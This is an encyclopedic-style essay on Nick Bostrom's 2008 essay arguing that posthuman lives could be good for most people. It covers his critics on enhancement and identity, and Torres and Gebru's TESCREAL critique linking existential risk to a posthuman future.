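# Nick Bostrom's "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" and the TESCREAL critique

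## The essay, its author and its critics

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) is Nick Bostrom's essay in moral philosophy on human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's abilities above their normal level. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. Since 2023, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have placed him near the center of a critique of transhumanism, of the movement to prevent human extinction, and of much of the thinking behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

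Bostrom first circulated the essay in 2006. Springer published it in 2008 in *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (pp. 107–137), an academic collection on medical ethics edited by Bert Gordijn and Ruth Chadwick. John Wiley and Sons reprinted it in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (Bostrom, 2013, pp. 28–53). One of the anthology's two editors, Max More, had co-founded the first organized transhumanist group in 1988, so the reprint placed the essay among the movement's own texts.

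### What Bostrom means by "posthuman"

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, which is a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" who does not use new technology. He lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as an ear for music, a sense of humor or a gift for mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people. Bostrom does not claim that the list is complete. Nor does he claim that the capacities are sharply separate, since emotion and cognition overlap.

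Bostrom measures posthuman capacities against the best that anyone alive can manage. Someone whose memory improves from poor to the finest in the world is still human in his sense. In the early stages of a transformation he imagines, your bad knee heals, difficult books begin to make sense, your jokes improve, and you give up four hours of nightly television to play the saxophone in a jazz band. All of these changes fall within the natural human range. By your 170th birthday, you feel stronger than ever, have invented new art forms, and talk with your friends in a language that can express thoughts no unaided human could have. You now exceed the human range in several capacities, but one is enough to make someone posthuman. A person whose mind and body were in full vigor at 170 would qualify even if the mind were an ordinary one.

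Bostrom measures healthspan in years of full health and activity, so a long life alone does not qualify as posthuman. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman, lived to 122. Bostrom grants that she stayed in relatively fair health until close to her death, but she had lost much of the vigor she had in her twenties. He notes that at least some people already remain quite healthy, active and productive until 70, so a posthuman healthspan has to run far past that age, though he doesn't say how far. By his standard of "greatly exceeding," the 170-year-old clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a fully vigorous woman of 95 does.

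Having a capacity also doesn't require using it. A person with a posthuman healthspan could decide to die at 80, and Bostrom points out that someone might want the option of a much longer life while doubting they would ever use it.

The other two capacities, cognition and emotion, are harder to measure. Cognition has no single scale, and Bostrom writes that it is not even obvious how readily a good memory should forget things. Emotion is harder still. Most people would agree that lifting someone out of a suicidal depression improves their emotional capacities, but beyond such cases, what counts as an improvement depends on what sort of character one admires. Bostrom settles for calling an emotional capacity posthuman when it is much more excellent than anything a current human could achieve unaided. Unlike counting healthy years, applying this standard requires a value judgment.

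Bostrom concedes at the outset that the word "posthuman" often causes more confusion than clarity, and it has at least two other meanings. In a footnote he distinguishes his from the "completely different" concept in the work of the literary scholar Katherine Hayles. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) is about a change in how people understand themselves, especially the habit of thinking of the mind as information that could exist apart from a particular body. A person with no enhancements can be posthuman in her sense, whereas Bostrom's sense requires a change in the person's capacities.

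In the other, popular meaning, posthumans are a new species that replaces ours. Torres similarly describes the transhumanist aim as the creation of a "superior new race". Bostrom's definition applies to individuals. One person could become posthuman, and keep the same friends and job, while everyone else stayed as they were. The definition does not concern species or descent, though it does not rule out replacement. It also leaves open whether a posthuman must once have been human, because Bostrom wrote "a being". The abstract of the 2013 reprint has the narrower "a human being".

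### Transhumanism, existential risk and longtermism

Before writing the essay, Bostrom took part in the transhumanist movement of the 1990s and founded the World Transhumanist Association with fellow philosopher David Pearce. His definition of a posthuman follows the spirit of a guide to transhumanism that he wrote for the association in 2003.

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) summarizes it as the view that enhancement technologies should be widely available and that individuals should have broad discretion over which ones they apply to themselves. Elsewhere Bostrom lists the enhancements under discussion, including much longer healthspans, an end to disease and unnecessary suffering, and greater intellectual, physical and emotional capacities. The list also includes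 space colonization and superintelligent machines as further transhumanist themes. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, says transhumanists want people to have everything from new senses such as echolocation to the mathematical skill of John von Neumann.

These accounts differ from Torres's in emphasis. Bostrom starts from what an individual may choose, while Torres starts from a project to re-engineer the species. Transhumanists have emphasized both. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, wrote of humanity transcending itself as a whole. Bostrom traces transhumanism's origins further back, and begins *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) with the claim that the desire for new capacities is as old as the human species.

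Bostrom is better known for the idea of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the term for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A global recession affects everyone but people recover from it, and genocide can permanently destroy a people but not humankind, whereas an existential risk is both global and terminal. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would qualify, but a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. An existential risk need not involve extinction. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, gives the example of permanent global totalitarianism, under which billions of people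 might go on living.

Many writers use "existential risk" more loosely than Bostrom does. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres observed that in most of the literature the term seemed to mean simply the extinction of our species. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader, since it could include whatever intelligent beings come after *Homo sapiens*. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in part to study existential risks, and he published the essay on posthumans from there.

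Longtermism came later. Torres dates the word to 2017, though people were working on existential risk under other names well before that. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the key priority. The usual argument is that if civilization survives and spreads, nearly all the people who will ever live are still to come, so even a small improvement in their prospects could outweigh a large benefit to people now. Torres, a critic of this view, often quotes the most extreme figures: an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people, most of them digital minds in computer simulations, against the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty. A person can have ordinary concern for later generations without being a longtermist. Torres cares about climate change and the storage of nuclear waste for the sake of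 people not yet born, but rejects the view that humanity has a duty to fill space with as many happy people as it can.

### Torres, Gebru and the acronym

Torres has first-hand experience of these movements. In *TESCREALism* (2023), an interview with the writer R. U. Sirius, Torres recalled encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and disliking it. Torres's second published paper was a critique of it. Torres later came to think that the technologies were inevitable, so it was better to join the transhumanists and help the project go well than to oppose it. Torres became "a sort of transhumanist", spent years among people working on existential risk, and published an introduction to the subject in 2017.

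Torres explained the later break at a public event in July 2023 (transcript in Truthdig, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*). Reading scholars who were not white men had made the movement's picture of the future look impoverished to Torres. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how to compare outcomes containing different numbers of people, had made the arguments for longtermism look weaker than its supporters supposed. Torres also saw a danger in the history of utopian movements that turned violent, because if the goal is utopia and the ends can justify the means, it becomes hard to say which means are ruled out. Torres's book *Human Extinction*, a history of Western thinking about the end of humanity, came out the same year.

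Gebru is a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, the tendency of automated systems to treat some groups of people worse than others. She co-founded the organization Black in AI and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when, by her account, the company fired her for raising concerns about its technology and its treatment of staff. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She had never been a longtermist, and at the July event she said she read this literature only when she absolutely had to. She was interested in the influence of eugenics on the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at all kinds of mental work.

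Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" while writing a paper on that effort, to avoid repeating which person belonged to which movement. Torres gave Truthdig's audience the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. The descriptions below follow Torres's own accounts and Globaia's digest of the finished paper.

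| Part | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits. |
| Extropianism | The first organized transhumanist movement, libertarian in its politics, looked forward to limitless growth in intelligence, order and vitality. |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a "Singularity", after which change outruns human understanding. |
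| Cosmism | Future minds, some of them artificial or uploaded from human brains, should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better by studying probability and their own biases. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can with limited resources. |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, or the key one. |

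Two of the names can mislead. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, not the school of Descartes and Leibniz. Cosmism mainly means the version that another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel, set out in 2010, although Torres traces its history back to nineteenth-century Russian thinkers.

The term "TESCREAL" spread before the paper was published. By June 2023, when Torres explained it in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the *Financial Times* had used it and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. Torres claims in that article to have coined the term in the draft written with Gebru, but DAIR credits them both on its *TESCREAL* page. The journal *First Monday* published the paper, "The TESCREAL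 Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence", in April 2024.

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, with Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it, and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top. Torres is less clear about who counts as a TESCREAList. The June article first applies the label to someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later to anyone with links to more than one. Many people who give to charity on effective altruist advice and read LessWrong would meet only the looser definition.

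Two charges recur in this critique. Torres argues that existential risk was "tightly bound up with transhumanism from the start", and that concern about it therefore stems from a wish to protect a posthuman future. Gebru and Torres argue that the moral framework behind much of the drive for AGI is, in the words of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", the twentieth-century effort to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. They also argue that the prejudices of that tradition survive among the people building AGI today.

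## The argument that a posthuman life could be good, and good for us

Bostrom defends two claims in the essay. The first is that some possible posthuman modes of being, meaning sets of capacities and other general features of a life, would be very good. He adds that others would be wretched, as some human ones are. The second is that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. By this he means that for most people now alive, there is at least one possible way of becoming posthuman that could be very good for them.

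Bostrom needs both claims because a life can be good to have without being good for a particular person to change into. Both are about well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. He assumes that humans and posthumans would have equal moral status, so a better life doesn't make anyone count for more. He calls a mode of being valuable in the same everyday sense as money, which usually improves a life but can also get its owner robbed and murdered.

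He sorts objections to posthumanity into five levels.

| Level | Objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It can't be done | Creating posthumans is impossible and will remain so. |
| 1 | It is too difficult or costly | Treatments have side effects, or research takes money from more important areas. |
| 2 | It would be too bad for society | Inequality grows, or humans and posthumans come into conflict. |
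| 3 | Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives | Everything becomes too easy to be a meaningful achievement. |
| 4 | We couldn't benefit | Whoever came out of the change would no longer be you. |

Bostrom answers only levels 3 and 4. He grants that feasibility, cost, risk and social consequences are "obviously important" to what we should do all things considered, but he sets them aside. That omission matters for the charge of eugenics. He also assumes that his posthumans live in a society adapted to them, with opportunities broadly like those people have now. A reader could therefore accept both of his claims and still oppose every actual attempt to make someone posthuman.

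### Why a posthuman life might be good

Bostrom starts from what people already want. They install air bags, demand higher pay for dangerous work and donate to medical research. They drink coffee to stay alert and meditate to become calmer. He infers that valuing posthuman health, thought and feeling only extends ordinary values, and that anyone who denies that these are valuable would have to give up many common ethical beliefs.

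But people can want a little more of something without wanting vastly more, and most name a modest figure when asked how long they would like to live. In a 2005 poll for ABC News and *USA Today*, which Bostrom cites, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or older. Yet 64% said that living to 100 would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people treated the earlier question as an idle game in which they could show they had accepted death, and the later one as more like a real choice.

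The wording of the questions allows a simpler explanation, that people want more years if those years are healthy. Pollsters asked for the preferred age "based on your own expectations of what old age is like", and many people expect illness. The later question described the habits of someone trying to stay well. This explanation fits Bostrom's argument, though hoping to reach 100 is much more modest than hoping to be in full vigor at 170.

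Bostrom's main argument is that we should trust the people best placed to judge. He calls it "Millian", after John Stuart Mill, who held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most paraplegic people find their lives worth living, and they are in a better position to know. By the same reasoning, a woman of 90 can judge the value of another year better than she could at 20. Bostrom cites a 1998 study in which researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining life they would give up for excellent health. Of these, 40.8% would give up none, 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve, and the rest, about three in ten, would give up more.

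The study is good evidence that frail old people value their lives more than others suppose, since the patients would trade away significantly less time than their own surrogates expected. But it is not direct evidence about life at 150. Bostrom also cautions that if fear of death is irrational, people close to death may be worse judges of the value of an extra year than other people are.

For cognition, Bostrom relies on personal observation. People with high ability seem at least as eager to improve as everyone else, and a gifted musician will usually practice more than someone with no ear for music. Fame and money explain some of this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and instruments, and guesses that the most able would still work hardest at what they were good at. Unlike an extra $100 to a millionaire, an extra degree of musicality still seems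 to mean a great deal to a musician. If gains in ability are rewarding throughout the human range, he thinks it implausible that they would stop being rewarding just beyond it.

Bostrom gives the best reply to this argument in a footnote. If people become highly able by working at it, the most able may be those who already wanted the ability most. Their eagerness would then reflect that earlier desire rather than any special insight into what high ability is worth. The solitary confinement case doesn't help, because the prisoners would have had their inclinations before they were confined. Better evidence would come from people whose abilities had risen without their seeking it, but Bostrom offers none.

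Bostrom is even more tentative about emotion. He compares us to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, but he takes no firm stand on whether posthuman emotional capacities are possible. He also does not think that agreement among the best judges would prove his case. On one theory he considers, something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it were she perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. Nobody alive meets that standard for posthuman capacities. He therefore offers his argument as support for his view, but accepts that new information could overturn that support.

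Bostrom has another argument for the same conclusion. The space of modes of being open to someone with posthuman capacities is far larger than the space open to someone with human ones, because a posthuman could live out more courses of life, think more thoughts and feel more emotions. He doubts that all the best modes of being lie within the human space. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes, forests and the sea. Even before anyone explores this land, it would be reasonable to expect great riches there.

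It would be just as reasonable to expect great dangers. The best of a million lives picked at random will probably be better than the best of a hundred, but the worst will probably be worse too. The size of S<sub>P</sub> supports the claim that some posthuman lives would be very good, but it doesn't show whether the tribe should leave the valley. Bostrom suggests that we might aim specifically for the good possibilities, but whether we would reach them depends on the questions of feasibility and risk that he has put aside.

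### Becoming posthuman and remaining yourself

Suppose that Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man, agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own, even by Bloggs's standards. It doesn't follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He would lose his memories, goals and personality, and the resulting man, however happy, might not be Bloggs.

Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman is different, because a person could keep these things. This is clearest for healthspan. Bostrom writes that if a scientist were going to stop his body's aging overnight, he might worry about not waking up if the procedure failed, but not if it succeeded. The philosopher Walter Glannon argued that memories and plans cannot keep someone the same person over 200 years or more. Bostrom answers that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, and that old people often remember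 their early adulthood well. He adds that Glannon's reasoning would also make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children don't plan decades ahead.

Large gains in cognition or emotion are a harder case. Bostrom lists seven conditions under which the argument that identity survives is strongest:

- (a) The changes add new capacities or strengthen old ones, without sacrificing any.
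- (b) They happen gradually, over a long period.
- (c) The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- (d) The new capacities don't stop her from using the old ones from time to time.
- (e) She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- (f) She keeps many of her old relationships and social connections.
- (g) The transformation fits her life story and her idea of herself.

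He doesn't insist on all seven, and he sees no reason to be stricter about technology than about migration, a change of career or a religious conversion. His own imagined transformation may not fully meet (f). While still within the human range, the character stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and makes new ones who discuss more serious things than football. By age 170, the old friends could no longer follow the character's conversation.

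The essay's title comes from Bostrom's comparison of becoming posthuman with growing up. You have far greater capacities than you had as a baby, though you have lost a few, such as the ability to learn a new language without an accent. If the standard for being the same person is loose enough to cover you and that baby, a future posthuman could also be the same person as you. Under a stricter standard, you and the baby are different people, but nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

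This is a good reply to anyone who objects to the size of the change, but a weaker reason to want it. A baby has no marriage, vocation or considered view of what matters, so it has little to lose by growing up. Billions of adults can also describe adulthood from experience, while nobody can do the same for being posthuman.

Bostrom considers what an adult might lose. In his example, Mr. Bloggs is devoted to Mrs. Bloggs, and one of her most central wishes is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even if it made him healthier and wiser. Bostrom treats this as a special case, since a posthuman could keep most commitments and finish many projects more reliably. Such cases are one reason he writes "most" people rather than "all".

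A deeper objection is that what is good for a creature depends on what kind of creature it is. On this view, a clover gains nothing by turning into a rhododendron, because it can thrive just as fully as a clover. Bostrom replies that a plant has interests only metaphorically, as a clock "needs" winding. A person also has an interest in what she cares about, or would care about under certain conditions. A farmer ought to tend her crops while she farms, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to remain a farmer. Likewise, our need for sleep is no reason to refuse to become beings who don't need it.

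He also doubts that human nature sets a purpose that posthumans would fail to meet. If our purpose were to spread our genes, the ideal life for a man today might be to donate as much sperm as possible. If it were to develop our reason, as a tradition going back to Aristotle holds, greater cognition would help us fulfill it.

### Giftedness, radical change and human judgment

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), the political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement, a "drive to mastery" that he thinks crowds out appreciation of our talents as gifts that are not wholly our own doing. He rejects the usual complaints about fairness and autonomy, because nature already distributes athletic talent unequally and no child chooses its own genes. Parents learn what Sandel, borrowing a phrase from the theologian William F. May, calls "openness to the unbidden", because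 they cannot choose what their children will be like. If people could choose their talents, he expects they would lose humility and bear too much responsibility. A coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel also expects that successful people would feel less obliged to share their rewards if they no longer saw their talents as luck.

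Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that he makes no claim about what the desire to become posthuman expresses, or whether it marks someone as a worse person. This separates his position from Sandel's without refuting it, since a man can benefit from an operation that he wanted out of vanity. Any loss of solidarity would be a social consequence, and Bostrom has excluded those.

Guy Kahane, an Oxford philosopher whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the essay, responds to Sandel more directly. In *Mastery Without Mystery*, Kahane (2011) argues that Sandel confuses mastery with willfulness, the refusal to accept any limit on one's will. People who try to bring about something good are trying to meet a standard they did not invent, and mastery requires a world that resists them. Banning a technology to preserve chance is also an exercise of control. This is a strong argument against Sandel's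 fear that enhancement would leave us with nothing to affirm outside our own will. It doesn't settle the worry about solidarity, which depends on how people would treat one another.

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, up to roughly the best that humans can now do, but rejects radical enhancement far beyond it. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that ways of existing "properly valued by members of one species may lack value" for members of another (quoted by John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011). In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar gives the example of Jane Austen's novels, which we care about for what they tell us about human beings. On his view, we have less reason to value a future as our own if we would outgrow those novels and human ways of loving a family. Bronstein (2010), in *Book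 review*, shares Agar's doubt that posthumans would still enjoy chess, since few humans much enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair as chimpanzees do.

Bostrom gives a partial answer in his essay, where he argues that a listener who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs, and that posthumans could create a culture of their own. He gives a better one in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, where his letter appears with one by the sociologist James Hughes. He writes that many of us may have reasons to develop posthuman capacities that are "available from our present human evaluative standpoint". Someone who longs to understand physics, or to know her great-great-grandchildren, already has a reason by her own values to want a longer life and a better mind.

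Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, raises a harder problem for Bostrom. In the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over sleeping humans, who keep their memories but lose the capacity for love and ambition. The changed humans are certain that they are better off, and try to convert everyone else. Their testimony is worthless because the change altered the values by which they judge it. If becoming posthuman had a similar effect, even posthumans who remembered being human would be poor judges of which life was better.

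Bostrom's conditions reduce this danger, since the person keeps many of her basic desires and chooses every step. Danaher, too, has asked Agar why the transition couldn't be gradual. Yet someone could approve of each small step and still become someone her earlier self would have refused to become. That can also happen between the ages of 20 and 80, and few people think the 20-year-old should be able to forbid it.

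Agar's other arguments are less persuasive. He doubts, as Glannon did, that memory could sustain a person's identity over two centuries, but a reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that enhancement might just as well strengthen memory. Agar also thinks that a chess player whose brain implant provided the abilities of the computer Deep Blue would miss the experience of developing a talent over many years. He may be right, but Bostrom can accept that effort adds value and still compare posthuman capacities to health, which is worth having however one gets it. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, describes the stance behind such arguments as "some preference" for the values in our present mode of being. Such a preference is a reason against enhancement, but for some people the gains could outweigh it.

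Susan Levin, a philosopher at Smith College, makes the most sweeping attack in her book *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021). In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2021), she says that transhumanists prize reason above everything, reduce it to information processing, and want to eliminate negative emotions. She draws on Aristotle and recent psychology to argue that thought and emotion are too interwoven to treat as separate. In a review of the book, Landry (2021) mentions one of her examples of a trade-off, that Ritalin strengthens memory but disrupts control.

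Much of this criticism fits Bostrom's essay poorly. His account of cognition already includes humor and overlaps with emotion, and his imagined character still gets angry when anger is justified. Landry notes that some of Levin's criticisms apply only to some transhumanists. Martinelli (2022), in *An Aristotelian Resistance Against Transhumanism*, doubts that transhumanists need the view of human nature that Levin attributes to them. But Levin's point about trade-offs bears on condition (a), which requires gains without sacrifice and becomes harder to meet the more tightly our faculties depend on one another.

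In *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical*, Levin (2024) also questions whether we can judge a posthuman life at all. She draws on Immanuel Kant's view that human understanding reaches only objects of possible human experience, and argues that we therefore cannot rationally call an ageless existence better than ours. She takes Bostrom's comparison with growing up as a symptom of this problem, since he has to describe posthuman life in terms of a human process. She also discusses Simone de Beauvoir's novel *All Men Are Mortal*, whose immortal hero finds he can no longer commit himself wholeheartedly to anything.

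Levin's argument has little force against a longer healthspan. Bostrom's posthuman can still die, and a healthy 130th year is not beyond possible human experience in the way Kant thought God was. Her argument has more force against new emotions and new kinds of thought, which Bostrom agrees we can hardly imagine. But she concedes that we cannot confidently conclude that an ageless existence would be worse. This ignorance should make us less sure that a posthuman life would be good, but it doesn't refute the claim that it could be.

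Vaccari (2019) argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman* that the case for posthumanity needs a universal basis for valuing things, and that no one can supply one. That is a serious problem for anyone who ranks posthuman lives above human lives outright. Bostrom's claim that a posthuman life could be good for us depends less on such a basis, because a person can judge many of the benefits by standards she already holds.

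### How much the argument establishes

Bostrom's case is strongest for healthspan. Most people already want more healthy years, living longer need not threaten anyone's identity, and none of these critics gives a convincing reason why a much longer healthy life would have to be bad for the person living it. His case for greater cognition depends heavily on a guess about why able people want to become more able, and his case for new emotions is mostly conjecture.

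Since one posthuman capacity is enough to make someone posthuman, Bostrom's argument about healthspan could support both of his claims by itself. This result is more modest than his picture of 170-year-olds inventing new art forms might suggest. Someone could accept it and still think that nobody has a duty to become posthuman, and that it would not be a catastrophe if nobody did.

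## Existential risk and the loss of a posthuman future

In the essay, Bostrom argues only that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. Torres attributes a much stronger view to him and those he influenced. According to Torres, they believe it would be a catastrophe if humanity never became posthuman, and this is what they fear when they warn of human extinction.

Bostrom doesn't defend that view in the essay, where he never mentions existential risk, extinction or artificial intelligence. He comes closest when he writes that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would see a failure to do so as a misfortune, as we do when a child fails to develop adult capacities. But he means a misfortune for the individual, and people don't normally mature into posthumans.

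Torres has set out the charge at length in two articles that rely on Bostrom's other works and do not name the essay. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 article in Current Affairs, Torres quotes Bostrom's papers on existential risk and his "Letter from Utopia", which celebrates the ecstasies of posthuman life. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) quotes *Transhumanist Values* and a paper on existential risk that Bostrom published in 2013. The charge runs as follows:

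1. Some posthuman lives could be extremely good.
2. An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of humanity's potential.
3. That potential includes becoming posthuman.
4. So it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity stayed human forever.
5. So people in this tradition who warn of "extinction" do not mean the loss of our species.

The essay supports only the opening premise, and the conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone. Someone could think it terrible both for humanity to stay as it is forever and for our species to die out, just as a parent can fear both that a child will never grow up and that the child will die.

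### Three kinds of extinction

Torres tries to close this gap by distinguishing several meanings of "extinction". Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, with or without successors. It would happen if genetically modified posthumans appeared over a generation or two and the last ordinary humans later died out. Final extinction is the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* without successors, as might follow a huge asteroid impact. In normative extinction, humanity has successors, but they lack something essential. Torres's example is a population of intelligent machines without consciousness, which would leave nobody to enjoy art or feel happiness.

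| Case | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone and nothing replaces us | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conscious posthumans succeed us and the last *Homo sapiens* die out | Yes | No | No |
| Unconscious machines replace us | Yes | No | Yes |

Most people take "extinction" to mean the end of our species. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that advanced AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Probably few of them were worried about the quality of our successors. But according to Torres, TESCREALists care only about final and normative extinction, and would regard the end of *Homo sapiens* as "a cause for rejoicing" if conscious posthumans with the right qualities took our place. Torres (2025) similarly charges in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* that many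 technology billionaires see the replacement of humans by digital posthumans as progress.

The practical disagreement is narrower than this suggests. An asteroid impact and a takeover by unconscious machines would both end our species, so anyone who works to prevent them is also working to keep *Homo sapiens* alive. The same is true of Torres's favorite example of AI risk, a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips. The people Torres criticizes would disagree with everyone else only about whether to prevent our replacement by successors worth having.

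### Whether humanity's potential includes becoming posthuman

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk does not mention posthumans, and it leaves open what the potential of intelligent life consists of. But Bostrom then divides existential risks into four categories, three of which refer to posthumanity:

- **Bangs:** Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
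- **Crunches:** Human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** Posthumanity arrives in some form, but one that realizes only a sliver of the good it could have contained.
- **Whimpers:** Posthumans build a civilization that gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value.

Bostrom's crunches are good evidence for Torres's argument. Some would be bad by almost anyone's standards, such as a collapse after which people never recover modern technology. But Bostrom also lists "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult. He would classify this as an existential disaster even if people lived freely and comfortably for as long as the Earth could support them.

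Bostrom did not expect a crunch. He thought it much less probable than a bang and advised readers not to let it "play a dominant role in our thinking". His list of possible bangs includes nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence, all of which would matter to someone with no interest in posthumans.

In the interview with Sirius, Torres said that existential risk was at first defined as "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization". This is not Bostrom's wording, and it doesn't fit his categories, because one of them, the whimper, is an existential disaster in which people do create a posthuman civilization. Later in the interview, Torres described Bostrom as "foregrounding the potential of becoming posthuman", which is closer to the paper. Torres had drawn the same connection with approval in the 2015 article on how to define an existential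 risk.

*Transhumanist Values* links existential risk to the posthuman future more closely. Bostrom treats safety from existential risk as a requirement of the transhumanist project, since humanity cannot explore posthuman modes of being if it goes extinct. This gives transhumanists a special reason to prevent extinction, but they may also have others, just as a novelist who wants to stay alive to finish her book would presumably want to stay alive even without the book.

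By 2013 Bostrom had redefined his categories by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. But he kept the idea of changing human nature. In the sentence that Torres quotes, Bostrom writes that permanently closing off any possibility of transforming human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Torres takes this to mean that failing to create a new posthuman species "would be an enormous moral tragedy".

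Bostrom's sentence is weaker than that. He wrote "may", and he was describing the permanent loss of an option, not a decision to leave it unused. A government that banned its citizens from ever leaving the country would wrong even those who wanted to stay. Elsewhere in the 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that we could be badly mistaken about which futures are worth wanting, so we should preserve our ability to find out and change course. Someone who doubts that posthuman lives would be good could accept that argument.

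Other beliefs common among longtermists support the stronger view. If posthuman lives would be extremely good, and a future is better the more good lives it contains, then choosing never to create posthumans would be an enormous loss, even if everybody chose it freely. The philosopher Toby Ord comes close to this view in *The Precipice* (2020), where he writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Torres is therefore right that Bostrom and Ord count radical change as part of the potential they want to protect, but the quotations don't show that it is the only part.

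### Losing a species and losing people

A species can end without anyone dying early. If everyone now alive chose to take up enhancements, and their children did the same, biologists might eventually decide that *Homo sapiens* no longer existed, though nobody would have lost a life, a friend or a memory through the change. *Homo sapiens* would also no longer exist if a machine killed everyone. Someone who does not care whether future people are called *Homo sapiens* can still care greatly which of these happens.

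The essay is about the first kind of change. Bostrom writes that a posthuman might also remain a human being, depending on what we mean by "human". If the word is defined broadly, posthumans would be humans with an unusually good mode of being, and *Homo sapiens* might not disappear. He also allows that ordinary people could go on living in the society he imagines for posthumans.

Torres accepts that "legacy humans" might survive alongside posthumans, but suggests that the posthumans could keep us in pens like sheep or in their homes like dogs. Bostrom doesn't answer this objection in the essay, because he sets aside conflict between humans and posthumans as a question about social consequences. The objection is better than the complaint about the species because it concerns what would happen to people.

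Some of the people Torres quotes go much further than Bostrom. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted that humanity was in its last century, and suggested ways to speed up its replacement by machines. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller offered a "speculative argument" that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could have the planet's resources. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

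The essay does not support these proposals, because its second claim is about benefits to people who already exist. A person replaced by a happier machine does not benefit from the machine's happiness.

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that one could argue that a desirable posthuman world should include as many of the people then alive as possible, because many people want very much not to die. On that view, even a perfectly smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be an existential disaster, since nearly everyone alive in 2002 would be dead by then. He left open whether to accept this view.

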